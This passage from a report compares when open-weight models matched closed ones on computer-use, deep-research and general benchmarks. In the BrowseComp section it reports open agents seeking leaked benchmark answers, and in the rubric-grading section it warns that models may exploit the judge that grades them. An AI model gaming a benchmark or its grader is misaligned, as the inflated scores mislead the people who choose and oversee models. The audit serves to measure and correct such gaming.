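| Operator's model | Corrected OSWorld, up to 100 steps | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Corrected OSWorld | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed in full | 20.6 |
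| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 54.8 |

The 38.1% comes from Harshit (2025), *Test Scores of ChatGPT's All-new Computer-Using Agent "Operator" Might Blow Your Minds*. OpenAI had allowed its agent up to 200 steps. Step limits greatly affect some models' scores. XLANG Lab measured OpenAI's o3 at 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on the limit. The amount of work in a step also varies, because some agents can send several actions at once. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps on OSWorld 2.0.

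An agent's tools can also affect its score. Epoch AI estimated that an agent could do 15% of OSWorld tasks using only a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with scripts. Most official OSWorld 2.0 results come from agents that rely on the graphical interface, but the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could also run shell commands. That project used Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus as both the agent and the judge of answers that no script could check, while XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

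### Matching Claude's launch scores

ByteDance published UI-TARS on 21 January 2025, three months after Anthropic's beta. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens. It also ran the agent on hundreds of virtual computers to collect new attempts. ByteDance released the weights but not the training data.

Qin and colleagues compared the largest version with Claude on the original OSWorld, using screenshots alone.

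| Step limit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | UI-TARS-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.9 | 22.7 |
| 50 | 22.0 | 24.6 |

The lead at 50 steps is about ten tasks, which could be due to chance. The scoring rule also favoured UI-TARS. About 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible, and an agent passes one by reporting that it cannot be done. ByteDance counted a run as such a report if the model asked the user for help or never announced that it had finished, so an agent that ran out of steps could pass an impossible task by accident. This could have added several points to UI-TARS's score.

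UI-TARS-72B later scored similarly in an outside test, with 24.0% at 15 steps and 25.8% at 50, but that test used the corrected tasks and did not include the original Claude system. The evidence supports a match after three months, but the size of the lead is doubtful.

### Reaching Operator's score

Operator scored 38.1%, far above UI-TARS, and the first programs to exceed that score used closed models. XLANG Lab's results include CoACT-1, an open scaffold that reached 60.8%, and Agent S2.5 with o3, which reached 56.0%. Neither passes the score-match test because both use closed models. ByteDance's later versions of UI-TARS scored about 40%, but the company kept their weights private.

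XLANG Lab and Moonshot AI released OpenCUA, with weights, data and code, in August 2025. A revised paper added a larger model in October. The table gives success rates on the corrected version of OSWorld.

| Model | 15 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B (open) | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| Operator's model (closed) | 26.0 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B (open) | 29.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
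| Claude 4 Sonnet (closed) | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.5 |
| OpenCUA-72B (open) | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |

OpenCUA-32B beat Operator's model at every step limit seven months after Operator's release, which gives the best like-for-like date. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL matched OpenAI's published score of 38.1% in September 2025. The first open-weight model to exceed that score was OpenCUA-72B, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* dates to 1 October 2025. Both comparisons with the 38.1% score are loose because OpenAI tested its model on the uncorrected tasks.

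XLANG Lab maintains OSWorld and also built OpenCUA, so it was not a neutral judge. But it publishes the agents' code and complete records of their runs, which lets rivals check its results.

OpenCUA-72B narrowly outscored Claude 4 Sonnet about four months after that model's release. Two days before OpenCUA-72B joined the leaderboard, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 61.4%, 16 points more than the open model.

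### How open the recipe is

Wang and colleagues built the public part of their dataset, AgentNet, by having people record themselves doing 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. They then reduced the thousands of mouse movements and key presses in each recording to an average of 18.6 actions.

A model trained on the recorded actions alone completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The team therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for every step, including comments on earlier mistakes, and added this reasoning to the training data. As with LLaVA, much of the training text came from a closed model.

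Outsiders can't repeat OpenCUA-32B's training exactly. Wang and colleagues trained it on 41,428 recordings but released just over half of them, because Moonshot published only 5,000 of those it had made. They also mixed in general training data from Moonshot's Kimi team. OpenCUA, released ten months after Anthropic's beta, therefore passes the open-recipe test only with a reservation. It also used no reinforcement learning, which was central to Operator. *CUA-Gym*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, has since provided 32,122 tasks with automatic checks for that kind of training.

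| Test | Open artefact | Released | Months from Anthropic's beta | Months from Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, websites and phones | CogAgent (Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI) | December 2023 | –10 | –13 |
| Working version, tested on a desktop | Updated CogAgent | December 2024 | 2 | –1 |
| Score match with Claude's launch scores | UI-TARS-72B (ByteDance) | January 2025 | 3 | – |
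| Score match with Operator's model, same tasks and limits | OpenCUA-32B (XLANG Lab and Moonshot AI) | August 2025 | – | 7 |
| Score above Operator's published 38.1% | OpenCUA-72B | October 2025 | – | 8 |
| Open recipe, with part of the data | OpenCUA | August 2025 | 10 | 7 |
| Independent rerun | None known | – | More than 23 | More than 20 |

XLANG Lab has rerun other groups' finished models, which checks their scores but not their training. No other group is known to have retrained OpenCUA from the published files and obtained the same result.

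### Open and closed systems in late 2026

The original OSWorld no longer separates the leading closed systems, several of which score higher than the human participants in the first study, but OSWorld 2.0 does. In XLANG Lab's own runs of June 2026, with up to 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, and the open-weight models Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax M3 each completed 4.6%. No model completed any of the longest tasks, and less than 7% of each model's activity went to recovering from errors and repairing them.

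In October, *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison of eight models on the 82 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 that need no internet access. Each model worked first with only the mouse and keyboard, and then with a scaffold that let it write short programs combining clicks with shell commands. In one task, such a program compared an email draft with a saved copy and clicked Send only if the two matched. The table gives the results for two closed models and three from developers of open-weight models.

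| Model | Completed, mouse and keyboard (%) | Completed, with programs (%) | Partial score, mouse and keyboard (%) | Partial score, with programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 36.6 | 46.3 | 67.1 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 29.3 | 36.6 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 14.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.5 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 57.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9 | 22.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 |

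The scaffold helped the weaker models most. With programs, GLM-5.3-Flash completed as many tasks as Opus 5 did without them, and its partial score more than doubled. A buyer could easily pick the wrong model by comparing one company's result that used programs to another's that didn't. When all three models used the same scaffold, Astra completed 38 of the 82 tasks, Opus 5 completed 30 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 24, so the closed models still led. These results cannot be compared with XLANG Lab's from June, because the tasks and tools were different.

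Zhou and colleagues work for Alibaba, which made none of the five models in the table but competes with the companies that did. They published the records of all the runs, so others can check them. The claim that Astra finishes OSWorld 2.0 tasks in about 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI itself, which has not published the weights, full prompts or device-control software behind Astra's computer use.

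Benchmarks also leave out much of what happens on a person's own machine, where the user may be working in another window. Zhou and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Astra on four tasks on real Macs, using the same scaffold for both. Qwen3.8-Max used 19.4 times as many reasoning tokens as Astra and completed fewer tasks. Four tasks and selected runs are weak evidence, but Alibaba had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own model.

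## Deep-research agents

Matching the quality of OpenAI's deep research took open developers far longer than Hugging Face's two days. They took nine months to equal its score on a difficult search benchmark and about 20 months to publish a complete training recipe for an agent that good.

### How the agent works

A deep-research agent works in a loop. The model breaks the question into parts, calls a search engine, reads some of the pages it finds and decides what to look for next. It may abandon an unproductive line of enquiry. Once it has enough material, it writes a report with links to its sources. The scaffold runs the searches and fetches the pages, usually through function calling.

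Many questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, require an agent to base later searches on the results of earlier ones. In one, the agent must find which fruits in a 2008 painting were also on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner, identified only as a prop in the film *The Last Voyage*. The agent needs the ship's name before it can search for the menu.

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, represents a run as the sequence

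H = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T)

where each τ is a piece of reasoning, each a is an action such as a search, and each o is what the tool returned. The last action, a_T, is the report. The model reads everything so far before each step, so its input keeps growing. One user of Hugging Face's online demonstration got an error because the agent had sent 419,624 tokens to a model that accepted 128,000. Alibaba's agent can avoid this by keeping only the question q, a running summary S, and the latest action and result:

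(Sₜ, τₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ π( · | q, Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

where π is the model. The input then stays short however many pages the agent reads, but the agent has to search again for any detail it left out of the summary.

### Google, OpenAI and the open precursors

Google was the first leading company to release a deep-research agent. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced that Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it from 11 December 2024. The agent proposed a research plan for the user to revise or approve, searched for a few minutes and wrote a report with links. OpenAI released its agent on 2 February 2025, at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access on 25 February, three weeks after Hugging Face published its open version.

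Under the usual rule for start dates, the intervals would start from Google's agent. The score-match intervals instead start from OpenAI's release, because Google's announcement gave no benchmark score for its agent and Hugging Face and Alibaba both compared their agents with OpenAI's. The other intervals are given from both dates.

Google and OpenAI each trained a model for the task and built a scaffold around it. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, the company trained Gemini to break down a problem, carry out the research and combine the findings. It also wrote a task manager that lets a run continue after one step fails. OpenAI's model was a version of o3.

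Open developers had built simpler research tools before either company. GPT Researcher, from 2023, writes questions about a topic, searches the web for each and merges the results into a report with citations. Stanford University's STORM, from 2024, simulates conversations between writers with different perspectives and an expert who answers from web sources, then drafts a Wikipedia-style article. Both are scaffolds that initially relied on closed models. They mostly follow a fixed sequence of steps, so they are weak examples of a technique that depends on changing the plan. If they count, the working-version interval, measured from Google's release, is about minus 18 months.

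The fixed tools also seem to have been much weaker. Langfuse (2025), which makes monitoring software for AI applications, listed GPT Researcher among the open alternatives in February 2025. It judged OpenAI's reasoning significantly stronger than that of the other products it had tried.

### Hugging Face's 24-hour version

Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's results and publish the scaffold. It used smolagents, its own library for building agents, and borrowed a simple text-only web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, an open agent by Microsoft Research.

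The main change in Hugging Face's replication of OpenAI's Deep Research was to have the model write its actions as short programs instead of JSON requests. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* describes an agent comparing the price of a phone in several countries. With JSON, the agent has to look up each exchange rate, price and tax in separate steps, while a program can do everything in one loop. Hugging Face cited earlier research that found agents using code needed about 30% fewer steps.

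| System | GAIA validation set (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a scaffold | Under 7 |
| Hugging Face's agent, actions in JSON | 33 |
| Magentic-One | About 46 |
| Hugging Face's agent, actions in code | 55.15 |
| OpenAI's deep research, one attempt | 67.36 |
| OpenAI's deep research, 64 answers combined | 72.57 |

The validation set has 165 questions, so Hugging Face's agent got 91 right and OpenAI's about 111. Hugging Face credited most of its agent's improvement over Magentic-One to writing actions in code. In its own comparison, the code version scored 22 points higher than the JSON version. But the JSON version scored well below Magentic-One, which suggests that Hugging Face had not tuned it, so code probably helped by less than 22 points.

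Hugging Face reproduced the function of OpenAI's Deep Research and wrote an open scaffold for it, but did not reproduce the training. Hugging Face's announcement attributes the 55% score to o1, although The Decoder reported that the agent relied on open-source models. Ars Technica noted, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*, that developers could adapt the agent to open-weight models. Hugging Face called the agent a work in progress and expected it to need a better browser to match OpenAI's agent.

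GAIA is also a poor measure of what OpenAI had added. OpenAI's launch table lists the previous best score as 63.64%, less than four points below deep research's score. Hugging Face described its own 55% as the best submission with one attempt per question, so the 63.64% probably combined several attempts. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and blocked several websites during its test.

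### BrowseComp

OpenAI published a harder benchmark, BrowseComp, in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. Answering them requires many searches and evidence from several documents, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5%, and The Decoder reported that people scored 29.2%. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero without web access.

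The questions are hard because no single clue leads to the answer. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, state the principle formally for training questions that they generated in a similar style. If Cᵢ is the set of things that fit clue i, and t is the target, then each Cᵢ must be large but

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_M = {t}

For example, 300 journal articles might fit one clue and 200 another, but only one fits both. The agent has to work through many candidates, while a person who already has the answer can check it against the clues in minutes.

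### Open agents trained to search

In March 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere published Search-R1, which used reinforcement learning on checkable answers to teach small open-weight models when to search. The models searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and gave short answers, so Search-R1 reproduced only part of the technique. Alibaba's WebSailor, from July, searched the live web, but its largest version scored only about 12% on BrowseComp. In August, *BrowseMaster* described a scaffold around DeepSeek-R1 as the first open agent to exceed 30%, though its developers tested it on a sample of 200 questions.

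Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in September 2025. It started from an open base model with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for each token, and trained it in three stages:

1. **More pretraining.** The model read synthetic examples of agents planning, reasoning and choosing between actions.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** It imitated complete research runs by strong open models, after Alibaba had filtered out the poor ones.
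3. **Reinforcement learning.** Alibaba rewarded right answers, using a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO.

Live searches cost money and sometimes fail, so Alibaba tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia before training on the web. It concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Humanity's Last Exam, the other benchmark in the table, consists of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects.

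| Benchmark | OpenAI's deep research (%) | Tongyi DeepResearch (%) | Tongyi, parallel mode (%) | Kimi K2 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 67.4 | 70.9 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 44.9 |
| BrowseComp | 51.5 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 42.9 | 46.7 | 58.1 | – |

Alibaba's agent beat both benchmark scores that OpenAI published at launch, so the score-match interval is 7.5 months. However, its lead on GAIA is at most six questions, and its lead on Humanity's Last Exam may depend on which versions of the test were used. It was eight points behind on BrowseComp, which distinguishes better between search agents.

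In the parallel mode, several agents research the same question independently and a model combines their reports. This raised the score of Alibaba's agent above 51.5%, but the comparison is unequal because OpenAI's agent also improves when it combines several answers, as it did on GAIA.

Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, is the first open-weight model known to have passed OpenAI's BrowseComp score in a standard run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives its release date as 6 November 2025, nine months after OpenAI launched Deep Research. Moonshot AI built it as a general reasoning model, and the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that it can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. It has a trillion parameters, more than 30 times as many as Alibaba's agent. Moonshot AI reported the BrowseComp score itself. VentureBeat listed GPT-5, then three months old, at 54.9%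 on the same benchmark.

### Leaked and memorised answers

Agents that search the live web may find a benchmark's answers there. Pang and colleagues audited five open agents on BrowseComp. They flagged searches and page requests aimed at benchmark material, then used a language model to check whether the page matched the question.

| Open model | Runs that sought leaked material (%) | BrowseComp score (%) | Score with leaks blocked (%) |
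|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

On the questions where Agents-A1 had sought leaked material, blocking that material cut accuracy from 91.6% to 46.5%. These questions made up about a ninth of the runs, so the overall score fell by five points. The audit did not include Kimi K2 Thinking, but that model led OpenAI's deep research on BrowseComp by 8.7 points, more than any of the five audited models lost. It would therefore probably have outscored deep research even without leaked material.

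Answering from memory is a bigger problem with newer models. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions without searching, while a group of open models based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 averaged 1.5%. A model that remembers a likely answer only has to confirm it, so recent BrowseComp scores may overstate how much better closed models are at searching.

*OpenResearcher* (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs some of the original BrowseComp questions with a fixed set of human-checked documents. The fixed set should make tests easier to repeat, but scores on it are not comparable with scores from the live web.

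### Open recipes

Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch's weights, tools and evaluation scripts, but not its full training data. Search-R1's code and data were public, so the open-recipe interval is about a month for short answers drawn from a fixed source. For reports, the interval ends in November 2025, when Ai2 released DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its data and training code.

Recipes for stronger search agents followed in 2026. The second version of OpenSeeker, released with its training data, scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, still below OpenAI's 51.5%. In October, Pang and colleagues released the data, weights and code for Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6% with known sources of leaks blocked. Its base model's pretraining data is not public, so the recipe covers only post-training.

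The Glasseek recipe deals with a problem specific to long research runs. When the scaffold replaces old text with a summary, it splits one run into fragments. If training averages the loss within each fragment, tokens in short fragments count for more. In a run with fragments of 9,000 and 1,000 tokens, a token in the shorter one would have nine times the weight. Pang and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage of a fragment by its share of the run's length:

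Âₖ = (Lₖ / L) · Â

where Lₖ is the length of fragment k and L is the total. Averaging divides by Lₖ, so every token in the run ends up with the weight 1/L. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, the model scored 55.5% before reinforcement learning, 47.0% after a standard version without summaries, and 61.6% after the full method.

Pang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that their agent beats leading closed ones on almost all the benchmarks. Glasseeker-9B trailed GPT-5.2 by four points on BrowseComp, and the closed models in the comparison date mostly from late 2025. The agent did clearly pass OpenAI's original score.

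| Test | Open artefact | Released | Months from Google's agent | Months from OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, fixed steps | GPT Researcher | 2023 | About –18 | About –20 |
| Working version, closed model underneath | Hugging Face's agent | February 2025 | 2 | 0.1 (two days) |
| Working version, open weights, short answers | Search-R1 | March 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Score match, GAIA (near tie) | Tongyi DeepResearch (Alibaba) | September 2025 | – | 7.5 |
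| Score match, BrowseComp | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | – | 9 |
| Open recipe, short answers | Search-R1 | March 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Open recipe, reports | DR Tulu (Ai2) | November 2025 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Open recipe, above OpenAI's BrowseComp score | Glasseeker-9B | October 2026 | – | 20 |
| Independent rerun | None known | – | More than 21 | More than 20 |

The 20-month figure is the least certain. REDSearcher, from February 2026, scored 57.4% on BrowseComp, and Pang and colleagues list it among projects with public training resources. If those resources are enough to repeat its training, the interval is 12 months rather than 20.

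The two-day figure applies to programmers who were willing to pay OpenAI for each call to o1. Companies that could not send their questions to OpenAI had to wait until September or November for a comparable agent they could run on their own machines.

### Grading a report

GAIA and BrowseComp test whether an agent can find a short answer. Users of deep research usually want a report, which a simple script cannot grade. Evaluators instead write a rubric, a list of things a good report should contain, and usually have a language model check each item. A report that satisfies items worth 12 of 20 points scores 60%. On one such benchmark, ResearchRubrics, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists Google's agent at 63.69, OpenAI's at 60.67 and Alibaba's Qwen DeepResearch at 49.24.

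These grades are weaker evidence than checkable answers because they depend on the judge as well as the report. Two judges will agree on whether a name is right but may disagree on whether a report covers the main risks adequately, so the three-point gap between Google and OpenAI could disappear with a different judge. A judge that does not open the cited pages may also credit claims that the sources do not support, which is a concern because OpenAI warned at launch that its agent sometimes invented facts and might mistake rumours for reliable information.

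Another risk of training on rubrics is that a model may learn to exploit the judge, much as OpenAI's early chat models could exploit a reward model. Ai2 trained DR Tulu on rubrics but kept revising them during training to make them harder to exploit. Ai2 reported that the model matched or beat closed agents on several tests of long reports. This is the best evidence that open agents had caught up at writing long reports by November 2025, but it is less reliable than Kimi K2 Thinking's result on BrowseComp.

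Tests with checkable answers have the opposite weakness, because an agent can find an obscure fact and still write a muddled report. OpenAI had experts judge its agent's work on realistic tasks but kept the evaluation internal, so others cannot run an open agent on the same tasks. Google has since published DeepSearchQA, which tests how comprehensively an agent answers web research tasks (Haas and Basu Mallick, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). That is closer to what a report requires than finding a single short answer, but the benchmark does not measure how well the agent writes.

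## How far whole open models trail closed ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight model three to seven months behind the best closed one in overall ability. Tests with unpublished questions put it further behind, and analysts disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

### Epoch AI's index and the 5% rule

Epoch AI first estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, as TIME reported in November 2024. That is in line with the 16 months Llama 3.1 405B took to match GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 has 150.

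In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the highest ECI of any model and the highest ECI of any open-weight model over time, then measured how many months apart the two lines reached each score. An open model counted as matching an earlier model if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 against GPT-4's 126 and counted as having caught up after about 14 months.

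The second study also covers the period before the first, so its shorter lag does not reflect open developers becoming four times as fast in a year. It averages over all score levels, so the long wait for an open model to match GPT-4 is only part of the result. The average also includes the summer of 2024, when the gap closed because Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

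For its update of May 2026, Epoch AI went through the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May one at a time. For each day d it took the best open model available, o(d), and looked for the latest day t on which the leading model, f(t), was not significantly better:

lag(d) = d − max{t : P(o(d) beats f(t)) ≥ 0.05}

P is the share of bootstrap samples in which the open model comes out ahead. For each sample, Epoch AI draws benchmark scores at random from its full set until it has as many as it started with, so some scores repeat and others drop out, and then recalculates every model's ECI. The open model counts as having caught up if P is at least 5%.

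Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had 153.5. If an open model must have the higher score to catch up, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If it only has to beat a closed model in 5% of the samples, the lag could be two and a half months. That would be the case if Kimi K2.6 met this threshold against Gemini 3 Pro and the slightly stronger GPT-5.2 Pro, but not against the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 5 February 2026.

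The gap averaged four months over the 148 days, or six if the open model's ECI must be strictly higher. The four-month figure uses a looser rule, under which an open model can lose in 95 samples out of 100 and still count as level. This rule helps models with few benchmark results most, because their scores vary most from sample to sample. The average gap in ECI was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

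The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to count as a trend. It is well within the first study's margin of error, and one figure is an average over almost three years while the other is an average over five months.

The lag is longer for people who want to run a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

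### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, a gap that can be dated in two ways. A forward-looking approach measures how long others take to match a closed model, so it dates the gap to September 2024, when o1-preview was released. A backward-looking approach measures how old an ability is when an open model reaches it, so it dates the gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was released.

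Governments usually want the forward-looking figure because they need to know when today's closed abilities will be freely available. Nobody can measure it for the newest closed models, which open models have not yet matched. The backward-looking figure is available as soon as an open model comes out, and analysts can compare it fairly with earlier years because every gap in it is complete. However, it leaves out any ability that open models have not reached.

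The forward-looking gap and the backward-looking lag can differ a lot for the same release. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's ECI 8.4 months after GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5's forward-looking gap is 8.4 months. Kimi K2.6's backward-looking lag on the same day may have been as short as five months, because closed models did not clearly exceed its level until Gemini 3 Pro.

### Private and public benchmarks

A private benchmark is harder to train towards than a public one, whether on purpose or by accident, because its organisers keep the questions secret.

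In 2026, researchers measured how far open models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. They dated each of the roughly 110 gaps by the open model's release. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

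Several things could exaggerate the private figure. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there lowers the score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to reach a given score first by luck. But the two groups of benchmarks share no tests and still show the same trend, which makes the growth since early 2025 harder to dismiss.

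CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes both kinds of test. CAISI ran the models itself and combined the results with item response theory, a method developed for human exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the same function that OpenAI's reward model used to turn a difference in reward into a probability. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks and put the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points above it solves about 91%.

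By this measure, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The gap was much larger on PortBench, a non-public CAISI benchmark in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
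| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Non-public | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Secrecy is probably only part of the reason for the contrast. All three models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test could not show a large gap, and PortBench is much harder. But Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 stood between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it at most two months behind. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

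### SemiAnalysis's three periods

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that a benchmark is useful for only a few years, until the best models approach full marks. They therefore split the history of language models into three periods, each with different tests. For the current period they used four tests of agents, which cover software engineering, command-line work, web research and banking tasks. The best result in each period counts as 100, and a model's score is the plain average of its results relative to that.

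They ran most of the tests themselves and served each open model with the software and hardware in use when it came out. They found that the time open models took to match the first closed model of each period roughly halved from one period to the next. For each period, the table adds a second pair of models that an analyst could reasonably have chosen.

| Period | SemiAnalysis's pair | Months | Another possible pair | Months |
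|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 | GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 | 7 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview and the May 2025 version of R1 | 8.5 | o1-preview and the original R1 | 4.3 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The lag in the second series falls from 7 months to 4.3, then rises to 6. Two of its pairs come from SemiAnalysis's own results, in which DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2. The third pair, the original R1 and o1-preview, relies on a different test because R1 was 12 points short of the frontier on SemiAnalysis's composite but matched o1-preview's launch scores in mathematics and science.

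The choice of starting model matters most in the latest period. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but the firm started from Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. That is a sensible way to date a period, but it sets a lower target, which open models reached sooner.

A halving trend based on three points consists of only two ratios, and the analysts chose each period's models and tests after seeing its results. Matching the first model of a period has also come to mean less, because newer models now follow it sooner. By SemiAnalysis's count, leading companies released a model every 213 days on average in the first period, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. The three catch-up times therefore equal about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases, so open models are no closer by this measure than they were in 2024.

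Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their composite does not capture everything. Kimi K3 may score higher on it than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that also combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the scores of 324 open models as of 17 June 2026 and keeps the 23 that beat every earlier open model. Each model's lag is the time since the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

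These lags are shorter than Epoch AI's partly because yaroslavvb measures them on the day an open model comes out, when the gap is smallest. Epoch AI averages the gap over every day, including the weeks before a better open model comes out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind when it was released on 24 April, and almost four months behind by mid-June, just before GLM-5.2 replaced it as the leading open model.

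The high starting point is less certain. Artificial Analysis now scores old models on tests chosen for the models of 2026, and yaroslavvb warns that these tests cannot reliably rank the weakest ones. One small model from early 2024 appeared to lead all open models, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand because stronger ones were already available. DeepSeek V3 was well above these weak models, but its lag still depends on the index. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to reach V3's level were o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, which would make the lag 3.5 months instead of 9.8.

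Estimates of the gap between two models can change even within a single index. In October 2025, Epoch AI put Kimi K2 15 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, after more benchmark results and a new calculation, the gap was 9 points.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), published in June 2026, takes its date from extending the downward trend in open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index to zero. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe the forecast. He repeated the calculation for each of 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown slightly.

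On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's gap is shorter than Dborin's flat average.

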